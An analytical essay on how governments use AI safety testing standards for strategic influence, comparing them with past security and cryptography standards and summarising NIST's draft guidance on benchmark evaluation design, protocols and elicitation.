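# National standards for AI safety testing as a tool of state strategy

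## What an AI testing standard is and how it can give a state influence

Governments have begun to write their own methods for testing advanced AI systems, and several want other countries to use them. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and Singapore all have official programmes of this kind. The work began cooperatively, around the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) dates a change to early 2025, when governments turned towards winning a "global AI race". The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to counter Chinese influence in the organisations that write international standards. China wants to lead the world in technical standards for AI by 2035.

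### Tests, standards and certificates

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model or system. It may test what the model or system can do, such as finding a security hole in a program, what it tends to do when nobody steers it, or what a determined user can make it do. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because one worded the prompts better, allowed more attempts or marked the answers more generously. A testing standard is a published document that sets out in advance how to design, run, score and report an evaluation.

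The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes a standard as a formula for the best way of doing something, according to Council on Economic Policies' *Technical Standards in Services and Trade Governance*. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, takes a narrower, formal definition from a guide shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines a standard as a document with rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Compliance with a standard is voluntary under the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty that limits members' use of product rules as disguised protectionism. A document that firms must obey is called a "technical regulation".

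Somebody then has to check whether a product meets the standard. This is called conformity assessment, and it covers sampling, testing, inspection, certification and the accreditation of the laboratories that do the work. Without it, buyers have to take the seller's word. Two governments that trust each other's laboratories can agree to accept each other's certificates. Under this arrangement, called mutual recognition, an exporter has to pass the assessment only once.

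Government agencies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write standards, and so do national standards bodies, which in many countries are private or semi-private associations. These national bodies are the members of ISO. The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC committee founded in 2017. According to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024), SC 42 had 40 participating members and 25 observers in 2024, with the American National Standards Institute in the lead. Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia had few seats. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs a rival programme and had published more than 100 AI standards by 2024.

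Only a minority of these documents are test methods. Others describe management processes or set safety thresholds. In breath testing, for example, one document can describe how to measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, but the legal limit is a separate decision, and countries that use the same device set it at different levels. A bus company's procedure for checking its drivers every morning is a management process. Among AI standards, ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, is a test method for measuring how well a machine-learning model sorts items into classes. ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management process. Outside auditors can certify that a company governs its AI work responsibly, but the certificate does not include a score for any model. A safety threshold is the rule that a model with a given result may not go on sale.

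A government that exports a test method leaves other governments free to set their own limits. But it influences what they can regulate, since no regulator can set a limit on something that nobody measures. Lane quotes a 2024 NIST plan on the scarcity of measurement projects in SC 42, so a government that brings a working method there has had little competition.

### Five routes from a national method to foreign practice

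The most formal route is through an international standards body. A national agency develops and publishes a method, and the country's standards body proposes it to a committee such as SC 42. Delegations from other countries then comment, demand changes and vote, so the originating state gives up control of the wording in exchange for wider reach. If the draft is approved, ISO and IEC publish it under their own names. National bodies elsewhere then have reason to copy the text, because the WTO code of practice for standards bodies commits its signatories to use international standards as the basis for national ones. A company in a third country may end up following the method without knowing where it came from.

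A state can spread its standard more directly through law and government purchasing. Legislators seldom want to write laboratory procedure into a statute, so they refer to a standard, which makes a voluntary document binding in practice. A foreign firm that wants to sell in that market then has to run the test. The method spreads further if other governments copy the reference. Purchasing has the same effect without legislation when a ministry includes the test in its tender, because every bidder has to comply. China has also pursued adoption country by country. Da Fonseca Azevedo, citing reporting in *The Economist*, counts more than 100 Chinese agreements on standards with individual governments, mostly in the Global South. Even if Chinese standards fail at the global level, they could become normal in those markets and shut out Western firms that do not conform.

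A government can also give its test software away. A small laboratory abroad might use it because writing its own would take months. Its staff then write tests in the program's format, share them with colleagues, and train new recruits on it, and each of these steps makes it harder to switch to another program. The program's default settings, such as how many attempts a model gets or how answers are marked, spread with it, without anyone in the receiving country having to formally adopt a foreign method. Britain and Singapore both publish software of this type. The publishing government's influence is weak, though, if users may copy and modify the code, because they can then develop their own version independently.

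A state can also gain influence when other governments depend on its expertise or its access to models, which they cannot download. Testing a frontier model takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power and, usually, the developer's cooperation. Deshmukh (2026) points out in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* that leading American developers do not release the full weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) or the training data of their most capable systems. Most regulators abroad must rely on what the companies disclose or on third-party audits. A government whose staff can test such a model before release knows things that its partners do not. Those partners ask for its findings, send people to learn from it and join exercises it has designed, and in the process they pick up its testing methods. If the access rests on a voluntary agreement with a company, the company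 can end it, and the government's influence would shrink.

Finally, a government can test several named models and publish a ranking. Companies, banks and foreign ministries choosing a product read the ranking, but few read the method behind it. This gives developers a motive to do well on that particular test. Private leaderboards already have this effect. Deshmukh recalls that when Meta launched Llama 4, critics accused the company of submitting a specially optimised version to LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, while the model it released to the public reportedly did worse. The episode suggests that a visible ranking can change what developers do, though they may improve the score more than the product. It doesn't show whether buyers would trust a ranking from a government with an interest in the outcome.

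### The trade rule behind ISO adoption

Publication by ISO would give a standard prestige, and Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement would give it legal weight. When a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must use that standard as a basis for the regulation. It is exempt if the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate goal.

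Suppose a country decides that household robots with built-in AI must pass a safety test before import. If ISO has a suitable test, the country's officials can base their regulation on it. If the regulation follows the standard and serves a goal listed in the treaty (national security, health and safety, the environment or the prevention of deception), then under Article 2.5 it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a complaining country would have to rebut that presumption. If the officials prefer their own test and it may significantly affect trade, they must announce the plan early, notify other members, explain on request where it departs from the international standard, and take comments into account. For most trade ministries, using the ISO standard is much less trouble. The state that drafted the standard can therefore reach well over a hundred governments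 without having to persuade each one separately.

Officials used the rule's logic in an exchange over the EU's AI Act. The EU notified its draft to the WTO in 2021. In March 2022, da Fonseca Azevedo reports, China objected that the draft defined "AI systems" too broadly and gave market inspectors access to source code. The EU defended the definition partly on the ground that it had drawn on the one agreed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It relied on the text's international origin even though the OECD is a policy forum and the text was only a definition.

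The rule has several gaps that matter for tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It covers products but not services, and people mostly use chatbots as a service over the internet. The EU notified the AI Act, which also covers software outside any physical product, so it was willing to treat AI as falling within the treaty, but the legal fit remains unsettled. For conformity assessment, a separate provision, Article 5.4, requires governments to build on international guides and recommendations but expressly lets them depart from these for national security reasons. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks are almost by definition about national security. The presumption in Article 2.5 does not extend to conformity assessment. The main duty in Article 2.4 has an exception for "fundamental technological problems", a phrase that no WTO dispute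 had interpreted as of 2024. A government could plausibly invoke it against a test that newer models had outgrown. Government purchasing is outside the agreement and falls under a separate treaty that binds only some members.

The WTO text does not list recognised international standards bodies. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A closed group of friendly governments that agreed on a testing method would not qualify. ISO and the ITU both do, so a state can choose the one where it has more allies. China has put effort into the ITU, where governments matter more and company-led initiatives matter less.

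ISO adoption is probably most valuable for tests of ordinary AI products that cross borders in large numbers, and much less valuable for the more secretive kinds of frontier testing, where expertise and access to models are likely to matter more.

### Are standards strategic assets?

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, call evaluation "a strategic necessity" in *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy*. They describe benchmarking, by which they mean testing models against a fixed set of tasks, as "how great powers like the United States shape the international system". They argue that if NATO members test models in the same way, their forces can use AI together and respond jointly to threats, and the country that led the work on the tests gains standing. Ian Reynolds, also of CSIS, extends the idea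 to rivals in *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*. He wants internationally accepted tests for military uses of AI, for example in systems that warn of a nuclear attack, and he expects American leadership on such tests to make the United States the leader of the norms behind them. He concedes that states may hide systems that perform badly or refuse to take part to protect their secrets.

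These are policy commentaries, and neither offers a case in which a foreign government changed course because of an American benchmark. But the same belief also appears in countries on which American standards might have influence, which makes it harder to dismiss as a view held only in Washington. Deshmukh, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, describes American evaluation practice as the default template for other countries and regards this as a problem. She notes that Indian studies have found stereotypes about caste and religion in language models that Western fairness tests capture poorly. A country that adopts those tests also takes on their gaps. However, most of the many tests that American firms publish never become a common standard. Deshmukh herself reports that 63.2 per cent of the benchmarks that developers highlight when they release models appear in only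 one developer's releases.

Even a widely used standard may do little for the state that wrote it. Once a test method is public, a Chinese or French company can prepare for it as easily as an American one, and may score better. According to Lane, the main economic gain from a common standard is a saving for everyone in the supply chain, especially small firms, because they can design for one set of requirements and prove conformity once. The state's competitors share that benefit. A state might still value the standard because it wants products to be safer or prefers its own idea of safety to a rival's. It would then have influence over companies' conduct without any commercial advantage. Governments that promote standards as a way to win a race tend to treat influence and commercial advantage as the same thing.

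It is also unclear how much control a state has over its "national" standards. In the United States, the private sector leads the drafting, whereas China's government directs the process much more closely. American standards are voluntary unless a regulator makes them compulsory, and the engineers whom companies send to draft them bring their employers' interests. An American success at ISO may therefore be a success for a few firms whose aims only partly overlap with Washington's. But a government that lets companies draft can still decide what to fund, which national proposals to back and which standards to cite in its laws, so private leadership weakens the case that standards are a tool of state strategy but does not refute it.

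Other countries may also refuse a testing method they see as partisan and write their own. They could describe this in Deshmukh's terms as "evaluation sovereignty", the capacity of domestic institutions to design, audit and validate the tests that apply at home. Friendly countries quarrel over standards too. The United States has complained for years that European countries dominate ISO and use fast-track agreements between European and international bodies to turn European standards into global ones, with little chance for others to contribute early on. In their CSIS commentary, Jensen and Atalan want universities and independent researchers involved so that no single institution captures the process, and they allow that the credibility of American evaluations may matter as much as their technical accuracy. Fuelle and Lang go further and urge governments to back tests that rest on global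 consensus. The more openly a government presents a test as an instrument of national advantage, the less reason others have to accept the results, so much of the test's strategic value depends on its technical quality and the independence of the people running it.

### How anyone would know

There is very little evidence to settle these arguments. In February 2024 NIST's outside advisory committee recommended that the agency work out how to measure what standards achieve. NIST then commissioned the study by Julia Lane, an emeritus professor at New York University, and it appeared in January 2026. Lane found hardly any earlier work on whether standards of any kind meet their goals, and what she found was mostly descriptive. The literature on AI standards was "even more scarce or nonexistent". She suggests this is partly because the people involved often treat a finished standard as an end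 in itself.

Her study adapts a method from development economics to AI standards, but does not evaluate an actual standard. Development economists use the method to find out whether, for example, a school programme helped the children in it. The evaluator first writes down the chain of events that is supposed to lead to the goal: a committee receives experts and money, it drafts and produces a document, people adopt the document, and their conduct changes. The evaluator then estimates what would have happened without the document, which is called the "counterfactual".

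An invented example shows why that step matters. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI developers in a country publish safety test results, and a year after a new standard the figure is 50. If the figure in a comparable country without the standard also began at 20 but rose to 40, because customers everywhere were asking for results, the standard accounts for only 10 of the 30-point rise. The standard's effect would be 40 points if the other country's figure had instead fallen to 10. Good comparisons are hard to find, since firms that help to write a standard differ from firms that stay away, and might have behaved well without it. For questions about national influence, the right comparison is usually with a different standard, because without the American method a foreign regulator might have adopted a British one or waited for one from ISO.

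Adoption is easier to observe. Lane lists purchases and downloads, citations, surveys of likely users, and checks of whether published work follows the standard's instructions. Other signs are references in regulation, accredited laboratories and certified products. All of these can mislead, since people may download a standard out of curiosity and a law can cite one that nobody enforces. Effects on the final goals may take much longer to appear. Lane gives the example of agricultural research, where the most common wait for a return was 11 to 20 years, although she thinks AI may move faster. She accepts that some standards will have too few cases and too many other influences for a full evaluation.

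Her framework is about innovation and trust rather than power between states, but it applies fairly well to state influence. It leads to three questions for any government that claims influence through its tests: who used the method to make real decisions, what foreign firms, buyers or regulators did differently as a result, and whether they would have done it anyway.

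## Earlier national test standards in computer security and cryptography

Governments have promoted their own computer security standards since the 1980s, and other countries have adopted some of them. American criteria for testing secure computers became part of an international scheme, after the Europeans had written a rival set. An American encryption standard designed by two Belgians spread around the world. A random-number generator that NIST had endorsed turned out to be suspect, which hurt the agency's reputation. A Chinese standard for wireless networks failed to win ISO approval. Only the criteria for secure computers are strictly a testing standard. The others specify technology, but foreign firms and ministries considering them still had to decide whether they could trust the state behind them.

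### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The US Defense Department issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover, in 1983 and revised them in 1985. They came from an arm of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, and helped officials judge which computers were fit to hold classified information. Evaluators put each product in a class, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top. The class determined which protective functions a system needed and how thoroughly evaluators had to examine it. The criteria suited a military buyer, whose main worry was secrecy, better than a bank, which may care more about whether anyone can alter its records.

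France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published their own criteria in May 1990, and the European Commission issued a revised version in June 1991. The European criteria separated what a product does from how closely it has been checked. In January 1993, Canada published criteria that combined American and European ideas. A company selling the same product in all these markets could face several different evaluations. The governments then merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which ISO and IEC adopted as ISO/IEC 15408.

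Under the Common Criteria, the vendor writes a "security target", a document that lists the threats the product should withstand and the functions meant to stop them. The vendor can take these from a "protection profile", a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. A laboratory then checks the product against the security target. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7 describes how deep the check went. At EAL 1, the evaluators mostly test whether the functions work as described. At EAL 4, they also study the design and some of the source code, and at EAL 7, the developer must supply a formal, mathematical treatment of the design.

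A high level therefore means that the laboratory examined the product more closely, not necessarily that the product is safer. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a page of product documentation, warns buyers about this confusion. If a vendor leaves remote access out of its security target, nobody asks the laboratory to check it, and the product could earn a respectable level even if an intruder could easily get in that way. Much of the evidence also consists of documents that the vendor prepares, and the higher levels require more of them, which led to the long-standing complaint that certificates measured paperwork more than security. This is somewhat unfair to the laboratories, which do run functional tests and try to break in, but vendors do have an incentive to polish the documents. The same page also mentions criticism of the delay, because the vendor may have replaced the tested version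 by the time the certificate arrives.

In May 2000, the participating governments agreed to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL 4. A new arrangement replaced that agreement on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's federal information-security office. Under the new arrangement, governments recognise certificates based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which an international technical community has written for a product type. They generally recognise other certificates only up to EAL 2.

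Governments that had agreed to accept each other's security evaluations decided to accept a narrower range of them and to write more detailed instructions for those they still accepted. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* explains that the committee wanted results to be comparable, reproducible and affordable, and recognition to be based on a level that the shared profiles could achieve. It also wanted ordinary commercial products to become more secure without large price rises or delays. These aims suggest that certificates at the middle levels depended too much on which laboratory had done the work.

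The arrangement has survived this, and Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) announced in August 2025 that Cyprus had joined as a "certificate consuming" member, a country that accepts certificates without issuing its own. The American criteria therefore gained wide international reach, but only after the United States gave up its own text and agreed to share control with countries that had written competing criteria.

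### An open competition for an encryption standard

NIST had a mixed record with encryption before it tried a competition. Its Data Encryption Standard (DES), from the 1970s, scrambled data with a 56-bit secret key. Edward Felten of Princeton and Steven Lipner of Microsoft recount in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, that the NSA strengthened part of the cipher against an attack academics had not yet discovered. The NSA also argued for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key and caused lasting suspicion.

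DES became the normal choice in commercial products anyway. Smid (2021), who was responsible for its replacement at NIST, describes this history in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*. In 1986 ISO's members voted to make DES an international standard, but the United States voted against its own cipher. The American government restricted exports of DES products, so it presumably didn't want other countries to adopt them widely. ISO later decided that ciphers were not a suitable subject for standards. By 1998 a purpose-built machine could find a DES key in 56 hours.

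In 1993 the government announced a secret cipher called SKIPJACK, sealed inside a tamper-resistant chip, with a system that let officials recover the keys if a court allowed a wiretap. To reassure critics, it invited five outside experts to study the cipher. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but Smid writes that few people changed their minds. Manufacturers expected that nobody outside the United States would buy a product if the American government held a key to it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the key-recovery system, and by 2001 the scheme was practically defunct.

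On 2 January 1997 NIST announced a public search for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It held a workshop that April to discuss the rules, and the participants, rather than the government, proposed the key sizes. But most academic cryptographers stayed away because their travel budgets didn't cover government workshops. NIST held its later meetings alongside the field's own conferences, in Ventura, California, then Rome, then New York, and about 200 people attended each one.

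The call for entries went out on 12 September 1997. Anyone could enter, including foreigners. Entrants had to publish the whole design, supply source code and their own analysis of known attacks, and agree to charge no royalties if they won. NIST had no prize money. It offered fame to the designers and good research topics to everyone else. Twenty-one packages arrived, of which fifteen were complete. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001), in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, count submitters from twelve countries. (Smid's text gives ten countries, although his own table lists twelve.)

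The cryptographers then tried to break each other's ciphers. By the Rome meeting in March 1999, they had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen, including Deutsche Telekom's entry. In an informal poll at the meeting, 77 people wanted Rijndael, a cipher by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in the final and one did not. That August, NIST chose Rijndael and four other finalists. Three of the four were American, including one from IBM, and the other had designers from Britain, Israel and Norway.

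NIST considered scoring the finalists numerically but decided against it. Nechvatal and colleagues at NIST explain that many of the criteria were subjective and that there was little agreement on how to weight them. A scoring scheme drawn up without much public discussion would also have looked unfair. So the team made an overall judgement, with security first, after reading 37 conference papers and 136 sets of public comments. NIST announced on 2 October 2000 that it had chosen Rijndael and published the standard on 26 November 2001.

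The NSA could have spoiled the competition in two ways. If it had entered a cipher and won, foreigners might have concluded that the competition was rigged. It chose not to enter. The NSA could also have found a weakness in a candidate and classified the finding, forcing NIST to drop the cipher without explaining why. Smid says that NIST and the NSA discussed this problem and found no good answer. NIST went ahead, hoping the problem would not come up, and it didn't.

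Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Belgian university KU Leuven, described AES as a worldwide de facto standard in his contribution to the Visiting Committee's report. Preneel may have been biased in its favor, since Rijmen worked at the same university when he entered the contest, but Lipner also wrote that the competition was widely seen as fair.

It is harder to say what the United States gained. The cipher gave it no secret access and gave its companies no head start. Felten's answer is that American agencies have to follow NIST's standards, so they could not buy the most popular products if the rest of the world used something else. There was also a real risk that NIST would lose its role in setting encryption standards. Smid recalls that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules of the internet, was setting up its own standards committees, and that some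 people may have preferred NIST to leave encryption to the commercial sector. The world would probably have settled on some strong cipher without NIST, but the competition kept an American agency central to choosing it.

### The random-number generator that NIST withdrew

Encryption also depends on unpredictable keys, which a computer makes with a random-number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the cipher is. The NSA proposed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to X9, an American standards committee for the financial industry, and the committee added it to a draft in 2003. That draft also went to ISO and led to an international standard in 2005. NIST began its own version the same year and published it in 2006, according to Felten's chronology, or in 2007, according to Preneel.

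Problems with the generator were known before publication. It uses two fixed numbers, and by 2005 members of the X9 committee knew that whoever chose them could keep a secret way of predicting the output. The NSA had supplied the numbers. When NIST staff asked in October 2004 where they came from, they were told that the NSA did not want this discussed. Researchers then showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased. A simple change would have fixed the bias and closed the possible back door, but the NSA said it was unnecessary and NIST agreed.

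NIST's standard let users generate their own numbers but discouraged it, and a product had to include the NSA's numbers to receive official validation. More than 50 validated cryptographic modules contained the generator, though this doesn't show how many people used it. In 2007 the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about the back door in *Wired*, and NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret and no plans to withdraw the standard.

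In September 2013 news organisations reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, the reports claimed that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it. According to Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, NIST discussed the matter internally that autumn, an outside review began in February 2014, and formal recommendations followed in July.

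The outside experts did not fully agree about what had happened. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. In the history that NIST presented, Lipner saw many procedural failures but no clear sign of a deliberate attempt by either agency. Preneel, who had not seen NIST's internal documents on the generator, called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to judge whether it had been complicit. NIST said that it had trusted the NSA too much, that the committee had closed itself off from criticism, and that nobody had tracked the objections properly. It also had no specialist in the relevant branch of mathematics on its staff, so it deferred to the NSA, which had many.

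Cryptographers' doubts extended beyond the one generator to other numbers that the NSA had supplied, particularly those for NIST's digital-signature standard. Nobody has found a weakness in those numbers, and Preneel reports that most experts believe none exists. Felten nevertheless wanted NIST to generate new ones in public, because the agency could not prove that the old ones were safe. Lipner said that foreign governments and companies were especially worried, since they had bought American products built on NIST standards. In 2014, Preneel knew of no concerns about the security of AES, even though it was also a NIST standard.

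The Visiting Committee told NIST to document its decisions openly, hire more cryptographers, use competitions where it could, and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2014) listed its first steps, which included removing the generator from the draft standard, reviewing its other cryptographic documents and rebuilding how it tracked changes. NIST (2015) then reported wider changes to its processes and investments. NIST also began to require that a standard credit everything the NSA had contributed, which earlier standards had not always done. But a 2002 law directed NIST to consult the NSA, as NIST pointed out when the review came out. Preneel wanted this duty to end, while the committee asked only that NIST's management review it and seek changes where it hindered NIST's work.

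### China's wireless standard at ISO

WAPI, a Chinese method for protecting data on wireless networks, competed with 802.11i, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to support WAPI. To comply, a foreign manufacturer would have to work with one of 11 Chinese companies, according to slides by Ellinger (2006). Intel and Broadcom, two large American chip makers, said they would not make compliant products.

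The rule was due to take effect on 1 June 2004. On 21 April, after a day of talks with American trade officials in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi announced an indefinite delay, as eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004) reported.

China then tried to make WAPI an international standard, and disputes began early. Fleishman (2004), in *Chinese Delegates on WLAN Security Refused Entry*, reported that four of the six Chinese delegates to a joint ISO and IEC meeting, the ones who knew the technology, had failed to get visas. After more arguments in 2005, ISO and IEC put WAPI and 802.11i to parallel fast-track votes, which ended on 8 March 2006. WAPI lost, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006). Silicon Semiconductor reports that WAPI received 8 votes out of 30, against 24 out of 31 for 802.11i, while China Economic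 Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives WAPI 8 out of 25.

China asked ISO to annul the result and accused the IEEE group of "unethical activities", including conspiracy and intimidation. Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006) based this account on a report by the state news agency Xinhua, which gave no details. The Chinese group behind WAPI had already complained that its opponents had spread false information among the voting countries, according to CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006). The IEEE offered to help make WAPI work with existing standards. InformationWeek reported that China was meanwhile renewing its campaign for WAPI at home, with support from the Ministry of Information Industry.

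The vote is weak evidence about WAPI's quality. 802.11i was already in wide use, and a national body could have preferred it just to avoid having two systems. The American government had also used trade talks against WAPI before the technical committee could decide anything.

### What separated adoption from refusal

Outsiders could examine and attack every part of AES before they had to rely on it. They could not do this with SKIPJACK, and with Dual_EC_DRBG they could see the constants but not how the NSA had chosen them. Foreigners could also influence some of these standards. A Belgian team won NIST's AES contest, and European governments helped rework American security criteria into a standard that was partly their own. China, by contrast, presented WAPI to other countries as a finished standard.

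The cost and difficulty of adopting each standard also mattered, perhaps as much as trust. AES was free and worked in both software and hardware. SKIPJACK needed a special chip, and WAPI would have made foreign firms depend on Chinese partners that might also be competitors. Compulsion did not make up for these drawbacks. China backed down once the United States and the chip makers objected, even though it had a very large market to offer.

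Dual_EC_DRBG got into dozens of products despite public warnings, on the strength of NIST's reputation and its validation programme. This suggests that openness alone does not decide whether a standard is adopted. Preneel notes that NIST's standing among cryptographers had risen after the AES competition. In effect, trust earned through an open process helped a standard developed much less openly gain acceptance. A state can probably get a doubtful standard adopted this way for some years, but when the doubts come out, people also come to distrust its sound standards.

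### Where the comparison with AI fails

A published cipher does not change, so every failed attack on AES since its publication in 2001 is evidence that it is sound. AI developers replace their leading models within months and often modify them in between. A good test result for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and the test itself may be too easy by then. NIST took almost five years from announcing AES to publishing the finished standard, and it reviewed DES only about every five years. At that pace, an AI testing standard would be obsolete on publication. The Common Criteria already had trouble with ordinary software that changed faster than laboratories could certify it.

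Security standards also age. Preneel pointed out that every cipher gets weaker as computers and methods of attack improve, and he wanted each standard to have a schedule for review and an emergency procedure for withdrawing it. AI standards would need both, with much more frequent reviews.

The lack of an agreed specification is a deeper problem. A cipher has one simple requirement, that nobody without the key can read the data. A laboratory can check whether a product implements AES correctly by comparing its output with the right answer. Nobody has written an equivalent description of safe behaviour for a general-purpose AI model, which may have to answer a nurse's question about drug doses but refuse a similarly worded question from someone planning a poisoning. Governments also disagree about what a model should refuse. The Common Criteria avoid the problem by letting the vendor state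 what its product protects against, but an AI developer with the same freedom could leave out whatever its model does badly. Even for ciphers, Preneel says, users face different threats and a single number cannot capture security. NIST's team concluded that numerical scoring was unworkable even for the five AES finalists.

AES also benefited from complete openness, because publishing a cipher invites people to find its flaws. AI tests can't benefit in the same way, because developers can train their models on the answers to published questions, and some questions about weapons or cyberattacks are dangerous in themselves. A government tester will regularly find things that it can't publish. NIST and the NSA failed to solve this problem in the 1990s and were lucky not to face it with AES.

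The Dual_EC_DRBG failure applies more readily to AI testing because it was institutional. NIST lacked expertise, relied on an agency with a conflicting interest, and so could not challenge that agency's advice. A government AI tester may depend on intelligence agencies for knowledge of weapons and on developers for access to their models. It would need enough staff of its own to challenge either of them.

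## What an AI testing standard must contain to be credible

A ministry that receives a test result from another country's laboratory has to decide whether its own staff would have got the same result, and whether that result is relevant to the risk that worries them. NIST's draft guidance for evaluators, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, addresses much of this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

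NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of its January draft by late November 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a companion guide published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the draft. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks and software marks the answers. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI. It covers method, so a laboratory still has to find its own questions. Its three parts cover, in order, choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot serve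 every purpose and expects to publish guidelines for other types of evaluation.

### Deciding what to measure

Evaluators begin by writing down why they want the test. A company choosing between two models wants to know how each performs in ordinary use, so it needs average results at normal settings. An official worried about cyberattacks wants to know the most that a determined user could get out of either model, which requires testers to push both hard and record the best performance they get. One set of results will rarely serve both purposes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the draft already allows for high-stakes assessments of best- or worst-case behaviour.

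The Network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document their experiments and have them reviewed and approved before they start work on the model. This makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a measure on which a favoured model came first.

The evaluators then define the construct, which is the specific capability or tendency that the test should measure. NIST gives the example of developers who claim that a system is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark recorded only how often it answered maths problems correctly, which it could have done by remembering similar problems. A construct such as "answers graduate-level science questions" is narrower, but readers can see how far the result applies. If the construct has several parts, the evaluators should measure them separately. A maths test made of long English word problems, for instance, partly measures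 English, which matters if the test is meant for use in other countries.

The evaluators also need evidence that the test measures the construct, which is called construct validity. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A multiple-choice exam in virology is cheap and easy to mark, and a model that scores 90 per cent has textbook knowledge. But an amateur may fail because the cultures keep getting contaminated, which the exam doesn't cover. The ministry would want evidence that people or models with high exam scores also do better at the practical work. The Network asks evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it in theory, or predicts some later outcome. It also recommends human baselines, since nobody can tell whether 10 per cent is a strong result without knowing how people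 do on the same questions.

Automation can distort the choice of what to measure. Evaluators who have committed to machine marking tend to choose things a machine can mark, which may not include the skill they care about. The Network therefore wants evaluators to treat whether to automate as a separate decision.

NIST has tried another way of keeping tests close to their purpose. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method that organisations can use to build assessments from their own objectives. A hospital and a bank would have different tests, which probably improves validity for each but gives a foreign regulator less to compare. A government that wants others to adopt its methods has to choose how much of the test to fix centrally.

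### Fixing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, and even details that seem clerical can determine the result. It specifies which items the model is given, what tools and how many attempts it gets, and how the evaluators word the prompts and score the output.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent on a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view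 during a long task.

Both scores are accurate. The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare models, while 99.9 per cent shows what Astra can do with its maker's own tools. If a government required a licence for any model scoring above 80 per cent, whether Astra needed one would depend on the harness, so a standard that set the threshold without specifying the harness would be close to useless.

The Network says evaluators should always mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, whose score then shows little about what it could do.

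### Getting the model to show what it can do

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. Evaluators might reword an ambiguous instruction, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. If they do too little, they underestimate the model, but too much adjustment on the same questions fits the prompts to those questions and produces a score the model won't match on others.

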